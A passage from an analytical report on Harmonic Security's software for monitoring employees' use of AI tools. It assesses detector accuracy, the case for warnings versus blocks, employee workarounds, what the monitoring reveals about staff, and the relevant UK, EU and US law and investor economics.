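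Sensitive information can also be spread over several prompts. An analyst might ask how to value a rival, then how to borrow £2 billion, then how to keep another company's managers after a change of ownership. Each question could be routine, but together they suggest a takeover. A detector that checks them separately would probably allow all three. Ramrakhiyani and colleagues said they were still extending QueryShield to sequences of queries. Their smaller models also split any query longer than 512 tokens into parts and check each one separately, so they could miss a connection between parts of a long prompt.

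*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026), from researchers in Singapore, tests whether detectors can connect clues within a single message. In one example, a traveller asks a host for a juice box by the bed, a fridge that stays cold and a list of the carbohydrates in each meal. None of these requests reveals much alone, but together they suggest diabetes. The traveller might want a clinic, but not the host, to know about the condition, so each message comes with a policy on what the sender is willing to reveal.

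The benchmark has 5,000 artificial messages about personal characteristics such as health, income and occupation. Its main score, out of 100, rewards a detector for finding all the clues, naming what they reveal and following the policy:

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for finding personal data | 0.0 |
| Human reviewers without help, on 200 messages | 23.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best untrained model small enough for one consumer graphics card | 24.2 |
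| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, trained for the task, on 1,000 messages | 79.8 |

The benchmark assumes that a tool like Presidio has already removed names and other explicit identifiers, so Presidio's score of zero is less damning than it looks. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 7.7 to 79.8, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol on the same messages. A small model can evidently learn to combine clues, at least when the test messages come from the same process as the training data. In the University at Buffalo's *Your AI chat may reveal more than you think* (2026), management professor Shaojie Tang says that well-trained small models can detect privacy risks better than much larger ones.

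None of these tests covers employees trying to avoid detection, and someone who disguises information may get past a detector that works well on ordinary prompts. In another SANS paper, *When DLP Falls Short*, Gullickson (2026) concludes that companies need both software that reads content and network controls that work regardless of the application.

### What should a buyer measure?

A buyer can test a detector on its own employees' prompts before allowing it to warn or block anyone. PayPal tests new limits on AI spending the same way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a "shadow mode" in which the company logs what a limit would do before enforcing it. Running the buyer's existing DLP software on the same prompts would also provide the comparison missing from Harmonic's 96% claim.

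Reviewers then need to check samples of both flagged and unflagged prompts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports this kind of check on a language model that flagged posts in which AI agents revealed details about their owners. Human annotators rejected 45 of 376 high-confidence flags (12.0%) and 92 of 224 medium-confidence flags (41.1%). They also found six real disclosures among 361 unflagged posts (1.7%).

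The study reports the 12.0% and 41.1% as "false positive rates", but they are the shares of flags that were wrong. In this report's terms, the model's precision was 88.0% and 58.9%. A buyer should check which definition a vendor uses, because wrongly flagging 2% of harmless prompts is very different from having 2% of flags turn out wrong.

The 1.7% is also easy to misread. Suppose a detector correctly flags 2,470 of 100,000 prompts, and 1.7% of the roughly 97,000 unflagged ones are sensitive. The detector has missed about 1,650 sensitive prompts, so its recall is only 60%.

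Measuring recall takes more work than measuring precision. In the earlier example with 95% recall, only 130 sensitive prompts remain among more than 97,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. At 90% recall, the sample would contain two or three, too small a difference to distinguish the two rates reliably. A buyer could check more prompts from the legal and finance departments, or more with scores just below the threshold, and adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling. It could also test the detector on documents it already knows are sensitive, such as memos from old deals.

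The reviewers should know the business well enough to recognise a secret project and should decide before seeing the detector's answer. In *QuasiLeak-Bench*, people who saw suggestions from Claude Opus 5 scored 53.7, much better than without help but below the 60.1 Claude scored alone. They mostly accepted its suggestions and rarely found what it had missed. Reviewers who see a detector's flags first may therefore overestimate its recall.

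Confirming a low false positive rate also requires a large sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.2%, a buyer would need to test about 1,500 harmless prompts and get no mistaken flags. The buyer would also need separate results for each kind of data and each language its employees use, because the average can be good even when one detector is weak.

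## Do warnings and blocks change what employees do?

A block can stop a particular prompt, but the employee may still send the same data from a phone. Harmonic argues that employers should therefore coach people at the moment of risk and block only the clearest cases. Surveys support its claim that some employees get around restrictions, but there is much less evidence that coaching works better. The largest field experiments on workplace warnings concern phishing emails, and they suggest that a brief reminder can help even if nobody reads the attached lesson.

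### The argument for coaching

Harmonic Security says in *Turn your AI policy into controls you can prove* that blocking "pushes people toward personal accounts and tools you can't see." It compares AI bans to Prohibition in *Reducing Shadow AI Risks*.

Its alternative is coaching, which must reach the employee within a second, according to Harmonic Security's *Tailor interventions for a secure and exceptional user experience* (2025). The company assumes that most employees mean well and just want to get their work done, which seems reasonable, but the post has no data on whether the warnings changed anyone's behaviour.

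Executives interviewed for MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* also said bans are neither practical nor effective. Google Cloud says that dozens of security leaders have tried to block consumer agents entirely, and that this doesn't work. Both claims are opinions rather than measurements, and Google sells AI agents, so it benefits if companies allow them.

Harmonic has gone further and called blocking "futile", citing a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 75% of employees will be using "shadow IT" (unapproved technology of any kind) by 2027. But the forecast doesn't show how many employees would keep using a tool after it was blocked.

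Harmonic also writes that more than 90% of employees regularly use personal AI tools for work. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, cites what appears to be the same finding from an MIT study, but there the 90% is the share of companies whose workers reported such use. A company could count towards that figure even if most of its staff never used a personal AI account.

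### The argument for blocking

Paterson demonstrated the main weakness of warnings in a podcast interview, Unsupervised Learning's *A Conversation with Alastair Paterson from Harmonic Security* (2025). He pasted an insurance claim into the public version of Google's Gemini. Harmonic's software recognised the claim, held it in the browser and displayed a warning. Paterson dismissed the warning, and the claim went to Google. The security team would have had a full record of the incident but could not have retrieved the data.

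Employers can require employees to give a reason before overriding a warning, or remove the option to override. Removing it makes sense for a client's takeover plan or a working access key, because a single ignored warning could do serious damage. Blocking a chatbot's entire website doesn't depend on a detector, so it also stops employees from sending the chatbot a confidential memo that the merger model would have missed.

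Lumia, a competitor that monitors AI use at the network level, advises law firms new to AI to address the highest-risk areas first, for example by blocking unauthorised tools. A SANS article recommends approving most AI uses by default and restricting the dangerous ones.

Harmonic Security's advice allows for more blocking than its slogans suggest. The company concedes that blocking unapproved tools "can reduce immediate risk", and it sells controls that restrict personal accounts. So the disagreement is mostly about how much to block, which depends on how many employees would get around a block and how many would ignore a warning.

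### How many employees get around restrictions?

The best figures come from a May 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers that the polling company Centiment ran for Zapier, which sells software for automating work between apps. Zapier wrote up the results itself in *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*, published by Boston 25 News. In the survey, 26% said they had used a personal device or account to reach AI tools their employer restricted or blocked. Another 24% reported other workarounds, such as using a different browser.

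Zapier's headline figure, that 50% of workers have ignored AI restrictions, seems to be the sum of the percentages for the two answers, which is correct only if nobody gave both.

All the respondents worked at companies with at least 500 employees that already paid for AI tools, so having an approved alternative was not enough to prevent workarounds. Among people who used personal accounts for work, 53% preferred their own tools' interface or experience, 39% said getting an employer's tool was too slow or difficult, and 33% said the employer's tools didn't fit their needs. A wider choice of approved tools might persuade many of them to switch.

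But 43% wanted to keep their AI use private from their employer. Coaching wouldn't give them that privacy, since the software has to read a prompt before it can coach anyone. Harmonic's own monitoring could therefore also cause some of the displacement that the company blames on blocking.

The survey results are self-reported and unweighted, and Zapier's article recommends the kind of built-in controls that software companies sell. Respondents reported whether they had ever got around a restriction, not how often, and some of the restrictions may have been written policies without technical blocks. But the 26% appears to be a share of all respondents, including those whose employers restricted nothing, so the share among restricted workers may be higher.

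Other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Harmonic Security's *Why Copilot Alone Could Not Govern AI at a Global Investment Group* describes a firm whose employees regularly circumvented a policy that allowed only one AI platform. The firm responded by approving more. Cloud Wars reports that a board member of the accounting firm BDO described a client meeting to which many employees brought two laptops, one of them a personal machine for AI. Netskope found that personal-app use fell as employer-managed accounts spread, which suggests that better alternatives help, but other changes that year could also explain the fall.

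A block may reduce the total amount of data that leaves even if many people get around it. Suppose employees would otherwise send 1,000 sensitive prompts a month to unapproved tools. If a block moves 26% of these to personal devices and stops the rest, 260 still get out. If the employer uses warnings instead and employees override half of them, 500 get out. Blocking then does better unless a prompt sent from a personal device is, on average, about twice as harmful as one the employer can see. It might be that harmful, because the employer can't investigate it and has no contract with the AI provider. If employees override only a fifth of warnings, warnings do better even if both kinds of prompt are equally harmful.

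These percentages are only illustrative. Zapier's 26% is a share of workers, not prompts, and Harmonic hasn't published how often employees override its warnings.

### Experiments on warnings and training

In *Rescriber*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a browser extension fairly similar to Harmonic's coaching. It highlights personal information as the user writes to ChatGPT. The user can then replace a name with a placeholder or make a detail vaguer, so that a request for a New York itinerary mentions "near Central Park" instead of a home address.

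Twelve ChatGPT users tried the extension on an invented prompt and a real one, using versions based on a small Llama model and on GPT-4o. Both versions reduced unnecessary disclosure in every prompt. The GPT-4o version removed more because it detected more, but users liked the two about equally. People can therefore make good use of such suggestions when testing a privacy tool, but employees facing a deadline might not, and they might take less care over their employer's secrets than over personal details.

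Knowing about a risk may not be enough to change behaviour either. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) found a significant gap between people's awareness of privacy risks and what they disclosed. The chatbots in that experiment were designed to draw out personal information, unlike ordinary workplace tools.

Phishing research has much larger samples and takes place during normal work. Many employers send staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three such emails over six weeks to 4,554 employees of one company. They compared ways of responding when an employee fell for one, including the usual training page and a notice that warned of possible consequences but taught nothing.

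Employees who got the training did better on later emails than a control group, although few read the material. The notice without a lesson worked at least as well. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder to stay alert. Rewards for reporting suspicious emails made no observable difference.

This is encouraging for Harmonic's pop-ups, which are also short reminders, but less so for the explanations inside them. The phishing study also casts doubt on Harmonic's claim that coaching must arrive within a second to be effective, because telling employees about their mistake the next day worked about as well as telling them immediately. Speed still matters for stopping a prompt, but a message the next day from someone who has read the logs might do nearly as much to change habits.

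The study also found no significant benefit from mandatory training for the most susceptible employees. Harmonic suggests separate follow-up for "repeat offenders" and has connected its product to KnowBe4, a security training company. More mandatory training may do little for the employees who trigger the most warnings.

An earlier experiment at a partner company had a worse result. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (*Phishing in Organizations*, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make them more resilient to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. One possible explanation is that some employees mistook the training page for a security system that was protecting them from real attacks.

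Phishing also differs from AI use because a phishing victim has been tricked and gains nothing from clicking, whereas an employee who pastes a contract into a chatbot usually wants the summary. A reminder may work well for someone who forgot to remove a customer's name from an email, but it is less likely to persuade someone who knows the contract is confidential and has no other quick way to find out what it says.

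### Success stories from vendors

KnowBe4 says that nearly three in four users don't repeat a risky action after one real-time coaching message. But it mentions no comparison group, and many people wouldn't have repeated the action anyway. If 70% of uncoached users also don't repeat it over the same period, the coaching helped only about one user in 20.

CultureAI, which also sells controls on AI use, advertises a larger number in *How an International Law Firm Prevented 98% of High-Risk GenAI Submissions*. Stopping a prompt from going through is useful, but it isn't evidence that the employee learned anything or didn't use a phone instead.

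Even a fall to zero in passwords detected at one customer would be hard to interpret if the count came from the vendor's own detector. Employees might have stopped sending passwords, switched to personal devices, or started writing passwords in a form the detector misses. Without a similar group that saw no warnings, it would also be unclear whether something else, such as a new password manager, had caused the fall.

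### What false alarms do to warnings

In the earlier example with 25 independent detectors, only about a third of flagged prompts were sensitive. An employee who dismissed every warning unread would save time and be right about two times in three, but would also miss the correct warnings. Paterson says Harmonic's models are accurate enough not to be "noisy and annoying" for employees, but he gave no figure for mistaken warnings.

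Requiring a reason for each override makes it harder to click through without thinking, and the reasons may help the security team find bad detectors. But it also makes false alarms more irritating, and employees can type anything in the box. A mistaken block is worse because it gives an employee who wasn't sharing anything sensitive a reason to finish the task on a phone. So Harmonic's advice to block only when the detector is highly confident makes sense, though a higher threshold also lets more sensitive prompts through.

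A tool's design can make its mistakes less disruptive. *Casper* (2024) describes a browser tool that replaces names and other identifiers with stand-ins before a prompt is sent, then restores the originals in the chatbot's answer. Its name detector had a false positive rate of 13.3%, which would be intolerable if each error triggered a pop-up, but users would barely notice an unnecessary replacement. The people who tested Rescriber cared more about missed information than about mistaken highlights, perhaps because a highlight is easy to ignore. Neither approach would do much to protect a takeover memo, which may still reveal the secret after the names are changed.

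When monitoring misses an item, employees used to seeing warnings may also take the absence of one as permission. Some employees may have similarly mistaken phishing training for protection.

People don't necessarily tire of repeated security tasks. Employees in the 15-month phishing experiment kept reporting suspicious emails throughout. But they chose when to report an email, while a pop-up interrupts people whether or not they have time for it.

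### A trial that could settle it

A large employer could test the competing arguments by randomly assigning teams to three groups. In the first group, the software would only log sensitive prompts. In the second, it would show warnings that employees could override, and in the third, it would block the prompts. Assigning whole teams would reduce the chance that colleagues in different groups swap advice or send each other's prompts.

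All the teams should start with a month or two of silent logging to measure how much they normally send. This is practical, since Harmonic Security's *From Invisible to Governed* reports that the company's software ran silently at first at a British rail operator. The employer should also randomise within departments, because AI habits differ greatly between them. Harmonic Security's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time* found that operations staff did only 18% of their AI work on enterprise plans, compared with 81% for legal and governance staff.

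Researchers should mainly measure how much sensitive data reaches any AI tool, not the number of warnings or blocks. Harmonic's browser extension can measure this for personal accounts on work computers. For phones and home computers, researchers would need anonymous surveys, along with indirect signs such as a sudden drop in AI use at work or more files emailed home. Independent reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged prompts, in case employees have learned to rephrase sensitive information so that the detector misses it.

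If 20% of employees in the logging group send something sensitive in a given month, the trial would need about 900 people per group to detect a fall to 15%, using the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Assigning whole teams requires more people because teammates tend to behave alike. With teams of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the trial would need about 1,760 people per group, or 5,300 in total. That is only slightly more than in the 2024 phishing study, and far fewer than the millions of employees Harmonic claims to cover.

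The trial should run for at least six months, since employees who pay attention to a warning in the first week may ignore it by the twentieth. The employer should block working passwords and access keys in all three groups, because no result would justify knowingly letting them leak.

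## What does an employer learn about its staff, and what does the law allow?

Harmonic's Usage Intelligence can show an employer what its staff use AI for, how long they spend on it and, if the employer wants, which named person did what. It covers personal accounts as well as company ones. British and EU law allow this kind of monitoring if the employer has a specific purpose, tells its staff, and could not achieve that purpose less intrusively. Judging individual employees is a much harder purpose to defend than preventing leaks, which is fairly easy, and from December 2027 using the software to judge them will probably bring it under the EU's rules for high-risk AI.

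### From prompts to a record of work

Suppose a finance analyst asks ChatGPT why travel costs went over budget, uploads a spreadsheet, and then asks for a paragraph for the board. According to Harmonic Security's *Turn opaque AI activity into clear intelligence*, small language models identify the intent and context of each interaction and combine related interactions into a single task. They then group similar tasks into a use case, such as "board variance commentary". The use cases come from each company's own activity, so nobody has to write a list of categories or label prompts by hand.

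The models also take in files, the AI tool's responses and some actions by AI agents. An employer can view the results by department, employee, application and date, and can separate approved tools from unapproved ones. Harmonic Security says its *AI Usage Explorer* shows the time spent on each use case, the number of employees, the tools they used and the risk.

This dashboard displays summaries of tasks, not the prompts. Employers can mask or exclude particular employees and filter out personal conversations, although the software has to scan a conversation to identify it as personal.

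Other parts of the product do show prompts. Harmonic Security's *The AI Visibility Gap* says that someone investigating an incident can see the user, the tool and the prompt content. According to a copy of the company's help page *Create and Manage Users*, users with the Admin or Analyst role can read prompts and files, while Observers and Reporters cannot. An employee's privacy therefore depends partly on how the employer assigns these roles.

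### Does it show which AI use pays off?

On its product page, Harmonic promises customers that they will "see exactly where AI is paying off". Harmonic Security's *We just shipped AI Usage Explorer. Here’s why* (2026), published on 27 May, argues that token counts show what AI costs, while usage intelligence shows whether it is worth the money. A week earlier, Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) said that finding out whether AI produces results "requires measuring the outcomes, not the inputs". The earlier post is right, and the time spent on a task is an input, so measuring it does not show whether AI produces results.

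If two lawyers each spend 30 minutes reviewing a contract with Claude, the dashboard would show 30 minutes of contract review for both. But one might finish the whole job in two hours instead of three, while the other might find that Claude missed an important clause and have to start again.

Longer sessions are just as hard to interpret. Harmonic found that Claude sessions averaged 10 minutes 12 seconds per task, 73% longer than ChatGPT sessions, and in its press release called Claude "a clear winner for more analytical tasks". People may take harder problems to Claude, but they may also have needed more attempts to get a usable answer. Harmonic criticises companies for treating token counts as a measure of value. Session time has the same weakness, and staff who know their managers track it can easily increase it.

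A fair test would need data on the work itself. A legal department could give an AI tool to a random half of its contract reviewers for three months, then compare how many contracts each group completed and how many mistakes a second reviewer found. Usage data would help explain the result, for example if half of the people with access never opened the tool. Harmonic's posts about Usage Intelligence don't describe such a comparison.

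The data is better suited to decisions about licences. It can show that nobody uses an expensive tool, or that salespeople rely on personal accounts because the company hasn't given them anything else. Harmonic Security says that several customers changed their spending after seeing such patterns, and that some gave their lawyers enterprise accounts. Employers could usually make these decisions from department totals, without names.

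### The study of 1.9 million minutes

Harmonic's May 2026 study used data of this kind to measure how much AI use at work is personal. It covers 1,935,247 minutes of sessions with six AI tools over seven weeks ending in April. A large language model classified 74.6% of the time as business, 13.3% as personal and 12.1% as ambiguous.

On personal accounts, 64.5% of activity was for work. That figure may exclude ambiguous time, as the chart that breaks it down by plan does. If so, and if ambiguous time was as common on personal accounts as elsewhere, work made up about 57% of all time on personal accounts.

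Harmonic doesn't state how many organisations are in its sample, but its figures imply about 19 (658 hours of AI use a day in total, and an average of 34.6 hours per organisation). It has more than 100 customers and doesn't explain how it chose these. Its press release describes the data as "nearly 2 million AI conversations", but the figure is nearly 2 million minutes, or roughly 190,000 to 320,000 tasks at six to ten minutes each.

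The most surprising finding is that 45.6% of personal use took place on employer-paid enterprise plans. Harmonic Security presents this as the reverse of what security teams expect, with employees doing work on personal accounts and handling private matters on company ones. But the figure is a share of personal use, so it doesn't show how much of the activity on enterprise accounts is personal.

Harmonic does not publish the second figure, but its department data allow a rough estimate. Legal staff account for 19.5% of all AI time and 32.3% of enterprise use, and they spend 81% of their own AI time on enterprise plans. Enterprise plans would then account for about 49% of all AI time. The same calculation for sales and marketing staff gives 68%, so some of the published figures must use different definitions. On either estimate, personal use is 9% to 12% of the time on enterprise accounts,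 slightly less than the average for all accounts.

Harmonic also gives two explanations of how it obtained the data on personal accounts. It says its browser monitoring captured the conversations, but that it identified each account's plan through the AI platforms' "enterprise reporting API", which wouldn't normally include an employee's free ChatGPT account. The browser extension probably identified those accounts instead.

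The study says salespeople work on accounts "their employers cannot see", but Harmonic has this data only because the employers' own software read those accounts. The study doesn't say whether the employers had told their staff about the monitoring or the use of its results in published research.

### What prompts reveal about a person

People ask chatbots for help with things they wouldn't tell their manager. An employee might update a CV, draft a complaint about a colleague, or paste in a doctor's letter to understand a diagnosis. If they do this in a monitored browser, switching to a personal account doesn't hide it from the software.

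Summaries offer little protection in such cases. A summary such as "Drafting a resignation letter" reveals the secret without quoting the prompt. Removing the employee's name may not help either if the dashboard shows that one person in a department of four is preparing for job interviews.

Personal details also appear in prompts on other subjects. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues studied real conversations with ChatGPT and found identifying information in 48% of those about translation and 16% of those about editing code. The users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access, so they may not be typical of office workers.

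Some of the information is about people who never used the chatbot. Human resources staff accounted for 10.4% of the AI time in Harmonic's study, and their prompts could easily include a colleague's sick leave or a planned dismissal. The software's records can also be wrong. A manager who asks how to support someone with depression might be recorded as seeking help for their own depression.

### Does monitoring change stress or performance?

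Research on electronic monitoring at work gives employers little reason to expect better performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with 23,461 people. It found practically no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a small positive correlation between monitoring and stress (0.11), which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress between people.

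Workers had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive, but monitoring was associated with stress regardless of its form. These studies mostly concern performance monitoring, so they are more relevant to a dashboard of named employees than to software that occasionally stops someone from sharing a password.

There is less direct evidence on trust. In 2023 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, commissioned a survey in which 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. Personnel Today's *Workplace monitoring guidance* reports that, among those who believed an employer had monitored them, 25% mentioned monitoring of their emails, files, calls or messages. The survey does not show how monitoring changes people's behaviour.

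### British and EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after leaving the EU, requires an employer to have a lawful basis for monitoring. Consent rarely works because staff may feel unable to refuse, as the UK regulator, the ICO, explains in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. Employers more often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to show that they have a legitimate purpose, that the monitoring is necessary for it, and that workers' rights don't outweigh it.

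Information about health, trade union membership and certain other subjects has extra protection. The ICO gives the example of a bank that monitors all its email to prevent fraud and protect commercial secrets. The bank is likely to capture some messages to union representatives or occupational health staff, even though it isn't looking for them, so it needs an additional legal ground. The same reasoning would apply to a bank that reads every prompt.

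The hardest test for Harmonic's customers is showing that the monitoring is necessary. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* tells employers to consider the least invasive way to prevent data loss. The regulator also says that reading emails and messages is difficult to justify if network traffic data would serve the purpose. When the purpose is to prevent leaks, Harmonic's customers can reasonably argue that they need to monitor content, because a record of a visit to ChatGPT doesn't show whether the employee pasted in a client's contract.

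The ICO suggests blocking as an alternative to monitoring. An employer that blocks personal email and social media sites has less need to watch how staff use them. This is nearly the opposite of Harmonic's advice to monitor AI tools instead of banning them. For an employer whose main worry is personal accounts, blocking them on work computers may be less intrusive than monitoring, even if some staff then use their phones instead.

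An employer that has justified monitoring for security can't simply reuse the records to manage people. The ICO calls this gradual widening of purpose "function creep". In its example, an employer collects data from office network connections to see whether it has enough desks. To use that data to manage performance, the employer would need a new lawful basis and would have to assess again whether the use is necessary and proportionate. Harmonic has put AI Usage Explorer in all its products, so a customer that bought the software to stop leaks also has the means to start using the records to manage people.

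Employers must also tell workers what they monitor and why, except in rare cases such as a suspected crime. Harmonic Security's *Harmonic Explore* lists "silent logging" as an option that this kind of product should support. The software can lawfully show no on-screen warning, but only if staff already know that the employer records their prompts.

According to the ICO, an employer that bans personal calls but tolerates a few can't rely on the ban to justify monitoring. Many companies probably tolerate some personal use of AI in the same way, given how much of it Harmonic found on enterprise accounts.

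An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them, before it starts any monitoring that is likely to create a high risk for workers. The ICO requires one for monitoring emails and messages. Its guidance doesn't mention chatbots, but prompts can be just as revealing. Employers should also ask workers or their representatives for their views, or record why they did not.

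The employer remains responsible when it buys the software. A supplier that only follows the employer's instructions is a processor, with narrower duties. The ICO says a supplier that uses personal data for its own purposes probably becomes a controller, with full responsibility for that use. Harmonic's contract lets it use customer content to improve its service, and its research also uses customers' data, so Harmonic and the employer would need to check whether it is a processor or a controller for each use.

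EU countries apply their own version of the same principles and may add stricter rules for employment. The ICO is reviewing its guidance on particular monitoring methods because Britain changed its data protection law in 2025.

### A French fine for measuring the wrong thing

In December 2024 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company filmed its staff continuously, with sound. It had also installed software on some employees' computers that took regular screenshots and recorded "inactivity" whenever an employee didn't use the keyboard or mouse for 3 to 15 minutes.

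The CNIL objected that the software didn't measure working time reliably, because people also work away from the keyboard, in meetings or on the phone. The screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. The company had not done an impact assessment or given employees adequate written information, and several administrators shared one account.

Harmonic's software doesn't film anyone, and preventing leaks is a stronger justification for monitoring than counting idle minutes. But an employer that judged productivity by time spent using AI would face a similar objection, because an employee who spends less time with a chatbot may have finished the work sooner.

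### Works councils

In some EU countries, employers also need to involve elected staff representatives. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a say over technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A German company with a works council would therefore normally need the council's agreement before installing Harmonic's software, even if the company promised to use it only against leaks.

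In 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. One reason was that the employer couldn't see when or how employees used those accounts. That reason would no longer apply if the employer used software that reads prompts on personal accounts.

Negotiating with a works council takes time, but it can produce clearer limits than a privacy notice. The two sides can agree in writing who may see names, how long the employer keeps the records, and whether it may use them in disciplinary cases.

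### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The classification does not ban them, but it requires documentation, human oversight and informing workers. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply to workplace systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

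The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would treat Harmonic's functions differently depending on how an employer uses them. They are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Applied to Harmonic, the draft suggests the following:

| Use of the software | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Warns the employee about a sensitive prompt and tells nobody else | Not high-risk |
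| Blocks leaks and alerts the security team, with no other use of the records | Not high-risk |
| Shows AI use by department, without identifying anyone | Probably not high-risk |
| Ranks employees by how often they break the AI policy | Probably high-risk |
| Shows managers each employee's AI tasks and time to assess their work | High-risk |

The first case closely matches an example in the draft, a system that stops people from sending information to the wrong recipient. The exemption applies only if the system alerts nobody but the worker. Harmonic normally keeps a record for the security team, so its customers would have to rely on a different exemption, for systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for certain purposes, including protecting company assets.

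That exemption could be easy to lose. The European Commission counts whether employees follow workplace rules as behaviour, and mentions "employee risk profiling" as an example. A security team that investigates a single leak is protecting company assets. If the team keeps a list of "repeat offenders", to use Harmonic's term, and passes it to their managers, it is also monitoring behaviour.

The AI Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI* says this exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that an employer could also take on the software provider's legal duties by using a general tool for a high-risk purpose. So even if Harmonic sells the product for security and licence planning, a customer could make it high-risk by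 using it in performance reviews.

Harmonic already uses the AI Act as a selling point. On its page *GenAI compliance for regulated industries*, the company offers to detect when a customer's staff use AI for high-risk activities such as screening job applicants. The page doesn't discuss whether the data Harmonic collects on employees could make its own software high-risk too.

### Notice rules in American states

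American law generally gives employers more freedom. No federal law requires private companies to give staff a general notice of computer monitoring, but some states do:

| State | What the employer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Give written notice on hiring, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice at work | Up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one |
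| Connecticut | Give affected employees written notice of the types of monitoring and post it at work | The same amounts |
| Delaware | Give notice each day employees use the system, or once with an acknowledgement | $100 per violation |

New York's law, in force since May 2022, covers the monitoring of email and internet use. It exempts some processes that exist solely to maintain or protect a computer system and don't target a particular person. Software that only blocks leaks might qualify, but a dashboard of named employees probably would not.

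These laws require employers to disclose monitoring but not to prove that it is necessary. An employer could read every prompt and comply by telling employees so on their first day of work. California requires more of larger businesses. Since 2023 its consumer privacy law has fully covered employees. Employers must give them a notice about the personal information they collect, and employees can ask to see that information.

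### The employer's case, and how to limit the data

Employers also have duties to the people whose information their staff handle. If an employee pastes 10,000 customer records into a free chatbot, the customers have a privacy interest as well as the employee. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and an American hospital has to protect patients' records under the health privacy law HIPAA. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure, and the ICO accepts that monitoring can be part of doing so.

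Company Claude accounts wouldn't be private even without Harmonic, because employers could still retrieve conversations through the Compliance API, as Anthropic's *Visibility* confirms. Harmonic mainly adds monitoring of personal accounts and a comparison of use across AI tools.

An employer can meet most of its security duties without giving managers a record of each person's work. The security team needs to see flagged prompts and who sent them. The people who buy AI licences need only department totals, and the dashboard could hide any group with fewer than, say, ten people. Employers can also leave out conversations with union representatives or about health, though the software will sometimes fail to recognise them.

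Monitoring software can hide employees' names even from investigators until they need them. Microsoft's comparable product for detecting insider risks replaces names with codes such as ANON2340 by default for the staff who review alerts. Harmonic describes masking as optional, and an employer that doesn't choose it may hold more personal data than it needs.

Retention should follow the same division. The employer could discard harmless prompts as soon as the software has checked them, keep flagged ones until an investigation ends, and keep anonymous totals for longer. To measure how many leaks the detector misses, it can store a small random sample for a few weeks and tell staff.

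Employees also need a way to correct mistakes, since a detector can wrongly flag a prompt or give a task a misleading label. The ICO says workers should be able to see and challenge the results of monitoring, especially before an employer uses them in a disciplinary case. In Britain and the EU, employees can ask for a copy of their personal data. With few exceptions, the employer would have to hand over the task summaries linked to their name and any prompts it had kept.

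## Why would investors put $50 million into this company?

Harmonic's investors are probably betting that it will grow quickly and then sell to a larger security company for several hundred million dollars or more. Larger security companies are already buying its rivals. In 2026 Akamai paid about $205 million for LayerX, which also monitors employees' AI use in the browser. But selling Harmonic at that price might earn its newest investors no profit, so they must expect the company to be worth considerably more.

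Crosspoint hasn't published the calculations behind its investment. In Harmonic Security's funding announcement, Sivertson said that security has too often slowed the adoption of new technology, and that Harmonic lets companies adopt AI faster while keeping control. He gave no growth figure. In March 2026, Crosspoint led a $250 million round for TENEX.AI, which investigates security alerts for its customers. In that announcement, *TENEX.AI Secures $250M Series B to Bring Elite Cyber Defense* (2026), he did point to the company's growth, which TENEX.AI put at 318% a year. Harmonic may prefer to keep its sales private, but outsiders have to judge the investment mostly by comparing it with others.

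### Who is Crosspoint?

Crosspoint Capital Partners is a private equity firm that invests in cybersecurity, privacy and infrastructure software. Greg Clark, who leads it, previously ran the security companies Symantec and Blue Coat.

Crosspoint's first fund raised $1.3 billion in 2021, above its $1 billion target, according to Ropes & Gray's *Ropes Gray Serves as Legal Advisor to Crosspoint Capital Partners*. The fund's plans included buying whole companies and taking minority stakes in growing ones. TrueAdvisor's *Crosspoint Capital Partners, LP* reports that the firm manages $6.9 billion. Even if Crosspoint had supplied Harmonic's entire $50 million, that would have been only 0.7% of the money it manages.

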